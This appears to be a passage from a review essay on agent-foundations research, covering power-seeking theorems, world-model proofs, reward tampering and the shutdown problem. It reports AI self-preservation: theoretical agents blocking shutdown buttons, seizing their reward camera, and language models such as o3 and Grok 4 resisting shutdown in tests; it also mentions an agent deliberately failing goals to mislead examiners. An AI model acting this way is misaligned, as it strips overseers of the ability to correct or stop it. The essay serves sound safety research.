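Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard for any process that publishes theorems. Their algorithm combines the traders into a single trading firm and sets each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if a trader's orders could change abruptly at a certain price. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above profits whatever the price is. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at 49 cents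 and sells at 51 must then do nothing at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price.

"Logical Induction" proves many other properties of logical inductors, usually by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. If a program can quickly list theorems whose proofs get longer and longer, a logical inductor learns to give each one a high probability when it is listed, long before it is proved. It also learns to give about 10% to claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits. And it trusts its future probabilities more than its present ones. This partly answers another question from 2014, how an agent can trust a reasoner more intelligent than itself, but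 only when that reasoner is the same agent with more time.

The main weakness is that the guarantees hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop an agent from being a logical inductor, so one could be wrong about everything for the first billion days, and no test of a real system, however long, could show that it isn't a logical inductor. The algorithm also has no way to decide what to think about and doesn't choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is still an impressive answer to a question that had troubled logicians since at least 1950, and MIRI found it within three years of making agent foundations its main work.

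### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent agent would seek power whatever its final goal was, because power helps with almost anything. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a version of the claim that doesn't assume such instincts.

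"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward that depends on the state. It identifies which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions the agent could have, without assuming any particular one.

Suppose the agent has two actions. One shuts it down, which puts it in a final state that it can never leave. The other takes it to a room from which it can reach any of three other final states. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and we draw the rewards for the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Whatever the shape of that distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the best one is among the three reachable from the room is 3/4.

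The theorem doesn't need random rewards. The rewards 10, 7, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. Turner and colleagues call the full set of such rearrangements an orbit, and when they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that most members of every orbit do. The proof uses the fact that, for any assignment that makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with another final state's produces an assignment that doesn't.

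They also define power. The power of a state is the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ when each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If we draw rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of ½, the average of a single draw, and the room has a power of ¾, the average of the largest of three draws.

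In Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can move towards it and die or move away and reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score. By similar reasoning, a robot that crosses a room should usually avoid breaking a vase, because it can't put the vase back together, so seeking power in this sense isn't always harmful.

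*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still describes the theorem as one of the most recent and detailed of its kind. But the theorem gives less support to Omohundro and Bostrom than it appears to. Power here means having options. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek it would take power away from others, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also found an environment in which moving to a high-power state is a detour for most reward functions. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no general reason to prefer the room to shutdown.

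Counting every rearrangement equally is also questionable, because developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage dangerous behaviour.

The count also changes with what rewards can depend on. Shah pointed out that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function over whole histories. If rewards can depend on histories too, the majority favouring survival can disappear. In the mathematical model, an agent that has been shut down still picks an action at every step, though its actions have no effect. Suppose it has ten more steps with two possible actions at each, and its reward can depend on the exact sequence of actions. Then 1,024 histories follow shutdown and 1,024 follow survival, so neither outcome is optimal for most reward functions. Rewards for states are more natural than rewards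 for a particular sequence of actions that do nothing, but that is a judgement about which goals are likely, and the theorem relies on it.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Real systems are almost never optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that they don't have to be. They consider any way of making decisions that has an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. It is retargetable if, whenever some setting makes it choose from a small set of outcomes $A$, several rearrangements of that setting would make it choose from a larger set $B$. If there are $n$ such rearrangements, and they never lead two different starting points to the same new setting, then in every orbit

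$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}$$

In the example with four final states, $n$ is 3, because the reward for shutdown can be swapped with any of the other three. The 2019 theorem used one swap at a time, so it could show only that survival wins for at least as many members of each orbit as shutdown does. Turner and Tadepalli also apply the result to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible first actions, one of which is climbing down. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of the other actions as lead it to climb down.

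The theorem is now so general that it covers harmless systems. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with him dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple. A program that picks one of these endings at random survives two thirds of the time, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable. They also count a program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Both programs "tend to seek power", but neither would do anything if someone tried to switch it off. A dangerous system would have to keep working towards survival when people tried to stop it, and the theorem doesn't show that a retargetable system will do this.

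Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because developers want to be able to direct a system to many different tasks. That seems likely, but we would still need experiments to find out whether rearranging the rewards in training would rearrange the goals of the resulting network.

Turner has doubts about this himself. A footnote in the 2022 paper repeats his objection to Christiano that a network trained on rewards may not be trying to get them. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power only "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. If a chat assistant trained on people's ratings has learned habits of helpfulness and doesn't care about ratings, a theorem about most possible ratings is little help in predicting its behaviour.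 In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to narrow the gap between the theorems and trained systems by assuming that training gives an agent some goal that fits its training rewards. But part of the disagreement is over whether trained networks have goals in this sense.

### World models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world. For such agents, the theorem rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting directly to the world, which he called its own best model.

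Richens and colleagues assume a world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, for example "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault". The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. They also assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. They don't assume anything about the agent's architecture, its training or the consistency of its preferences.

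Let $p$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some other state. The theorem is that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$\left|\hat p - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof treats the agent's choice between two goals as a bet. Suppose a robot has a lever that opens a door 30% of the time, and we want to recover that figure from the robot's behaviour. We let it choose between pressing a red button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in 50 pulls, or pressing a blue button and then having it open more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it only decides which button to press. A competent robot presses blue when $k$ is 5 and red when $k$ is 25. It switches at around 15, which gives an estimate of 15/50, or 30%. Repeating this for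 every action and every pair of states recovers the whole model.

A goal with 50 pulls has a depth of 101. If the robot's success rate is never more than 10% below the best possible, the formula gives an error of at most 6.8 percentage points. Making this limit ten times smaller takes goals about a hundred times as deep. At a depth of 10,001, the limit is 2.0 points even for a robot with a tenth of the best possible success rate.

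The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If the lever breaks the door once in a thousand pulls, the limit on the error at a depth of 101 is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability. The robot could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the door can break. This matters for safety because many of the worst accidents are rare, which is also why ARC wants a better method than sampling.

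Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best.

The test of the method used agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. This is encouraging, though a world this small is a very easy test.

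The theorem also avoids the argument over coherence. In the 1950s Leonard Savage proved that we can describe an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences as if it had probabilities and utilities. But the same kind of description may fit an agent that chooses at random, in which case it gives us no information about what the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues assume only competence, which people can measure, and recover how the world actually works.

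But "contains a world model" is weaker than it sounds. The proof uses only the agent's behaviour, so a gigantic lookup table with the right action for every goal would also contain a world model. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The method also requires someone to list the states and describe goals in terms of them. A person could use it to find out how likely a lever is to open a door, but only if they already knew how to specify "door". It doesn't solve the diamond problem, where the difficulty is finding the carbon atoms in the machine's own description of the world.

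Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract models from capable agents and use them for safety, for instance in guaranteed safe AI. But an agent that wanted to mislead its examiners could fail some goals on purpose, and the theorem's guarantee would then no longer apply. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the world, and shown that agents with a narrower range of goals must also encode a model.

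### Selection theorems and natural latents

In 2021 John Wentworth proposed a research programme around what he called selection theorems. These are results about what systems will be like if something such as evolution, a market or a training process selects them for doing well.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and people can bet on heads at even odds as often as they like. Someone who bets a fifth of their money each time gets richer by about 2% a bet in the long run. Someone who bets half loses about 3% a bet, even though every bet is favourable on average, and someone who bets everything soon loses it all. After enough bets, nearly all the money belongs to people who bet close to a fifth. We can predict this without knowing why anyone bets the way they do. But the prediction covers only their behaviour, and Wentworth also wanted to predict internal structure.

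People have often cited a 1970 theorem for that purpose, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues, citing Wentworth's discussion, point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller responds to each situation in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every situation would meet that condition. To fix this, Wentworth supposed that a controller has to store a summary of its observations before it finds out which of many goals it will serve. If the possible goals are varied enough, the summary has to keep everything the observations reveal about the system. Richens and colleagues' theorem also depends on a variety of goals.

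Wentworth later studied when two agents with different models of the world must share a concept. According to *Natural Latents* (2025), the agents are guaranteed to be able to translate between their concepts exactly when those concepts are natural latents. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. It is natural if, once the latent is known, knowing one part of the data, such as $X_1$, gives no further information about another, such as $X_2$, and if each part alone is enough to work out the latent.

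Suppose someone picks one of two coins, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time, and flips it 2,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first thousand flips and $X_2$ the second thousand. The choice of coin is a natural latent, to a very close approximation. Either batch is enough to identify the coin, and once we know the coin, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second.

Now suppose another agent predicts the flips equally well but explains them with its own variable $\Lambda'$, which also accounts for everything the two batches have in common. The batches are then independent given $\Lambda'$. But we can work out which coin was flipped from either batch, and the two answers always agree. Independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so $\Lambda'$ must determine which coin it was, even if the agent has no concept of a coin.

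This is relevant to the diamond problem, in which one program describes the world with atoms and another with quantum fields. If many separate parts of the data each show that there is a diamond, any equally good model that explains what those parts have in common has to represent the diamond somehow. The same reasoning suggests that a concept could survive when a machine replaces an old theory with a better one.

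The result in *Natural Latents* doesn't show where in a network to look for latents, and the paper acknowledges that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Many things people care about may not be natural latents. A diamond shows up in many separate pieces of evidence, but whether someone consented to an operation may depend on a single conversation.

### Agents that maximise reward

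The results about AIXI depend on a stronger assumption, that the agent is trying to maximise its reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would take control of whatever provides the reward.

In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. Its reward might be the number on the box, or it might be the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

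The test is worth trying even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent currently gets a reward of 0.6 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 5%. By running the test, the agent loses at most one step's reward, or 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is right, it gains 0.4 on each of the remaining steps, or about 400 in total. At a probability of 5%, that is an expected gain of about 20. The test can only support the camera hypothesis, because the agent's only record of its reward is what the camera sends. Afterwards the agent has a strong reason to keep the paper where it is and to stop people from removing it.

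This argument has stated assumptions but is less rigorous than a theorem. The agent has to be able to think of both hypotheses, plan for the long term and lose little by running the test. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and it must be able to beat the people who try to stop it. None of this depends on the agent's architecture, but Turner's objection about trained networks applies here too.

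One response is to make power less useful for gaining reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes a variant of AIXI that maximizes only the reward in its current episode. It shares a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode, so nothing it arranged outside could increase that episode's reward. The paper proves that, with probability 1, the agent does worse than the human by more than any given margin only a finite number of times. This is at least a method, but nobody can run it, and the finite number could be very large.

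Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to almost any utility function over its whole history of actions and perceptions. To do so, they had to handle cases where AIXI's probabilities for what happens next add up to less than 1, which can happen because some of its hypotheses may stop producing output.

The missing probability might represent ignorance or the chance that the agent dies. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before it pays. The first step's reward counts for half its value, the second's for a quarter, and so on. If death has a value of zero, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If we instead ignored the missing probability and scaled the rest up to 100%, always choosing action 2 would be worth 2, so the agent would choose it. Giving death a value of zero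 can also go wrong, because the agent will prefer to die if every possible reward is negative.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists for their wider class of agents. For ordinary rewards, they also showed that AIXI's standard formula agrees with a cautious way of handling ignorance, which resembles Kosoy's worst-case rule. They cite the 2022 argument as a motivation, but their extension doesn't remove the problem by itself. The agent's history contains only its own actions and its sensor readings. If its utility is highest when the cameras show a diamond, it can get the same utility from a picture of a diamond. The designer would need a utility function that works out from the history whether the diamond is real, and nobody knows how to write one.

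### Diagnoses and methods

The power-seeking theorems and the argument about reward identify possible problems. Logical induction, the procedure for recovering a world model and the sealed-room agent each specify something to run or build. Natural latents and Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI instead help researchers state what a solution would have to achieve.

Only the world-model procedure has been tested on trained agents, and their environment had just 20 states. None of these results seems to have helped anyone fix a fault in a deployed AI system, which was Dewey's test in 2017, and Kosoy's regret bounds haven't either. So it is clearly possible to prove interesting things from few assumptions about an AI's design, but the resulting methods are a long way from use.

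The diagnoses can be useful without being efficient. A developer doesn't have to run AIXI to take the reward argument as a reason not to build a long-term reward maximiser. As Wyeth has argued, a simple model can be enough to show why a plan fails. The developer still needs to know whether training has produced such a maximiser, and can't learn this from any of these theorems.

The results are also hard to combine. Richens and colleagues show that a general agent must contain a world model, but they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Turner and colleagues' result that, for most goals, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown needs a state that the agent can never leave. No environment satisfies both conditions, so it would take a new proof to show that a general agent must know what its off switch does and will usually avoid being switched off.

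## Accepting shutdown: one problem at four levels of detail

Even without such a proof, developers would like an agent that lets people switch it off. Researchers have worked on this for more than a decade, starting from very different assumptions, so it is a good problem for seeing what each added assumption buys. Some assumed only an expected utility maximiser. Others added something about what the agent knows or prefers, trained networks to fit, or tested the language models people already use. (These steps don't match the four levels of assumption exactly, because the bare maximiser and the agent that is unsure of its goal are both idealised.)

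### A bare expected utility maximiser

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite its default incentives to resist. Shutdown is the crudest kind of correction, so they used it as a small model of the general problem. They looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
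2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent's expected value is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it blocks the button, so it will block the button whenever doing so reduces that 10 by less than 5.

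The programmers could make shutdown worth 12, but then the agent would expect 11 if it left the button alone and 12 if it pressed it. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the right value changes whenever the agent's prospects do. If the agent wins a lottery and normal operation becomes worth 15 while shutdown is still worth 10, the agent gains 2.5 by blocking the button.

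Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which recalculates the compensation for every action. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. After a press, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on the action $a$ it took beforehand:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

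In the example, the correction is 10 − 0 = 10, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore gains nothing by blocking a press and won't give up even 0.01 to do so. It still shuts down after a press, because by then it can't change the correction and can only try to score well on $U_S$.

The agent also won't give up 0.01 utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making the software halt them after a press lowers its utility by 0.01. $U_S$ is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press. If the agent includes the halting feature, it gets 9.99 with or without a press. If it leaves the feature out, it gets 10 either way, because a press brings −1,000 but raises the correction to 1,010. It will therefore write software that ignores the button, however low $U_S$ is for that outcome. This breaks the fourth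 requirement, and Soares and colleagues thought it would be hard to fix because the correction itself causes the problem.

The agent also has an incentive to arrange for the button to be pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose a coin toss decides whether normal operation is worth 10 or 0. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value of normal operation given no press is now 10, and the agent receives 10 as compensation after tails, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that evaluating actions by what they cause, rather than by what they are evidence of, might prevent this.

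"Corrigibility" found no utility function that met all five of its requirements. Even defining shutdown was difficult, since an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping every machine at once. The paper's few assumptions were enough to explain exactly why the obvious repairs fail for any expected utility maximiser, whatever its architecture, but not to produce a method for making an agent accept shutdown.

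### An agent that is unsure what people want

Soares and colleagues had also considered and rejected making an agent uncertain about its goal. They imagined an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would have a reason to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) got further by being more specific about the uncertainty. Its robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is, and treats the human's use of the off switch as evidence about that utility. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch,, switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

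Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the human knows which is true and switches the robot off only if the action is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot would therefore give up as much as 4 to keep its switch working, whereas the compensated agent wouldn't give up even 0.01.

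This gain comes entirely from the assumption that the human knows something. If the switch went off at random, waiting could at best match the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never a mistake in this game, and is strictly the best choice if the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

If the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, so the robot acts without waiting if the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so it acts without waiting if the human is wrong more than 5% of the time. A robot that is certain its action is good won't wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

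Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general condition for the case where the robot's beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how fast this probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions depend closely on what is good for them.

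Sometimes the robot should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the robot decides by its own estimate of who is more likely to be wrong. If it is mistakenly 99.9% sure of itself, it will bypass anyone who errs more than once in a thousand decisions, even though this is the kind of robot people would most need to switch off. The robot will also have less reason to defer to people as it learns more about them.

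Designers could keep the robot unsure, but this makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also leaves out any other source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with such a source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Later work extended the game without changing its conclusions much. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved it for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. The paper advises against building AI systems on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty.

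That advice is usable, and under the added assumption the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch instead of being indifferent to it. But the assumption is a strong one. The robot has to be trying to do what the human wants from the start, and producing such a robot is a large part of the alignment problem.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley (2024) wanted an agent that would accept shutdown even if its goals were wrong. *The shutdown problem* begins with three theorems about why this is difficult. First, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. Second, agents that distinguish finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. Third, patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice.

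An agent's patience affects how much it will give up to survive. Suppose a decision five steps from now could shut an agent down, and the agent can raise its chance of surviving that decision from 50% to 100%. Survival is worth 10 units of reward. If the agent values reward at each step at 90% of the same reward one step earlier, it will give up as much as about 3 units now. If it values reward at each step at only half as much as one step earlier, it will give up at most 0.16. The impatient agent is safer, but it would be poorly suited to managing a project that takes a month.

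Thornley's theorems apply to more agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues, because he assumes weaker conditions than expected utility maximisation. For example, he assumes that the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. He meant the conditions to guide the search for solutions. An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of them, so researchers can ask which ones a useful agent could be trained to violate.

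*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops completeness, which the 2015 theorems also assume. An agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between a short life and a long one only if they are exactly equally good, as in the example where shutdown had to be worth 10. With a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the wedding album, an agent can lack a preference even when they aren't. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer a long life with 50 paperclips to an equally long one with 40. It would have no preference between a short life with three paperclips and a long one with three million, meaning that it would choose between them at random.

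In practice, an agent rarely knows how long it will run. With some further conditions, Thornley proves that his agent will pick the option $X$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent's life has length $l$. (The rule applies when the options allow the same possible lengths.) The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

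Suppose an agent that leaves the button alone is equally likely to have a short life worth 2 or a long life worth 10. Interfering raises the chance of a long life to 90% but reduces the value of either life by 1. An expected utility maximiser interferes, because its expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 if it interferes and 6 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the unweighted sums, 2 + 10 and 1 + 9, and leaves the button alone.

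By the same rule, it wouldn't give up 0.01 to keep the button working, a fault it shares with the 2015 agent. Thornley limits his problem to shutdown and doesn't require the agent to repair safety measures or build obedient successors. In an online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a later paper on the proposal, a defender conceded that the proposal doesn't guarantee anything about what other agents such an agent might create. The defender thought the agent would probably copy itself, and the copies would accept shutdown too. To create an agent with different preferences, it would probably have to train one, and would then have its own alignment problem.

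Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the theorems leave out the effect of a person asking an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish tampering with a button from ignoring a direct request, and this distinction violates one of Thornley's conditions.

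Thornley doesn't rely on this because training may fail to produce an agent that cares about people's wishes, which are complicated. For example, an agent that avoids early shutdown is resisting if it does so by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. He expects a simple condition about the length of lives to be easier to train, and wants it as a backup. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Neither disputes the proofs, but they disagree about how much good will to assume in a future system, which the theorems can't settle.

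### Training a network to have the gaps

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't teach an agent to choose at random. If the agent can always tell what situation it is in, some best policy makes a definite choice every time. Thornley's training method therefore puts the agent in the same situation repeatedly, doesn't let it remember its earlier choices, and lowers its reward for repeating the same length of life. On its $i$-th attempt, the agent's reward for collecting a coin worth $c$ is

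$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this length of life, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of this length.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long life four times in a row. On its fifth attempt, the best long life earns 0.9², or 0.81, and the best short life earns 0.9⁻², or 1.23. An agent that remembered its earlier choices would now choose the short life, but one that can't remember them does best by choosing each length half the time and then collecting as much as possible. Thornley and his colleagues proved that every policy with the highest expected reward does this.

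In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues first tested the method on very simple agents that moved around a small grid. The agents learned to vary how long they ran before shutdown while still collecting coins well, but each was trained on only one grid.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) went on to train neural networks on 976 grids and test them on 200 others. In one grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. The researchers measured neutrality, which is 1 when an agent chooses two lengths of time before shutdown equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coins the agent collects for the length it chose.

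On the test grids, networks trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and about 0.74 for usefulness. An agent that picks one length 79% of the time also scores about 0.75 for neutrality, so those scores are less impressive than they look. Surprisingly, the usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of networks trained in the ordinary way. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from relying too heavily on details of the training grids.

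The version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on LessWrong, an online forum, adds results for two language models with eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written choices among short and long lives with better and worse outcomes. Before training, the probability of choosing a long life was 99.5% for Qwen and 78.9% for Llama. After training, it was 48.7% for Qwen and 50.2% for Llama, and both models almost never chose a worse outcome over a better one when the lives were the same length.

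The researchers then tested the models on 500 gambles like the one with 6 and 8.2, where interfering with shutdown raises the overall expected score but lowers it for each length of life. The training had included no gambles. Qwen's average probability of interfering fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. The share of questions on which interfering was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen, and from 53% to zero for Llama.

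This is better evidence than the grids, because the models applied what they had learned to a kind of choice they hadn't been trained on. But Thornley's theorem describes an agent that never gives anything up to influence its shutdown, and a 30% chance of doing so is well above zero. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length of life. And the models only picked answers from a list, whereas an agent would have to act on its choice.

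The results also bear on a dispute about Krakovna and Kramár's 2023 theorem, which assumes that every reward function that fits an agent's training is equally likely. A swapping argument like that of Turner and colleagues then implies that a patient agent will probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad objects that, under that assumption, training would teach an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations, whereas a network that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. Qwen's answers support him, though Llama's suggest that what a network applies to new situations can differ slightly from what its trainers meant to teach.

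Thorstad also thinks Thornley's method reduces performance too much. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 400, the ordinary agent would get 400 and the neutral one would average 201. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss. Thornley expects agents in the wider world to follow the summing rule instead of choosing at random, because they will rarely know for certain how long they will run. The researchers plan to test how useful such agents are but haven't done so. The summing rule also has drawbacks. A delivery robot that followed it would have no reason to slow down at a junction just to avoid being destroyed, although it would still try to avoid damage that left it running.

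### Shutdown tests on language models

Tests on existing models make the most detailed assumptions, since their results depend on a particular model, task and set of instructions. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

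When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. A clearer instruction to comply even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading models can resist shutdown and that this resistance can be hard to eliminate. DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were still unclear. According to Thorstad, the team tested three models and found that resistance disappeared once the prompt explained exactly what complying involved. It also disappeared when the prompt gave replacement by a more capable system as the reason for the shutdown.

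That last result is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive, because permanent replacement should have given them more reason to resist. It is easier to explain if they were trying to finish the maths problems and weren't sure which instruction took priority. But an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Omohundro argued that it would resist because it had something to finish, and the original runs fit that description. The clearer prompts may have changed what the models were trying to do.

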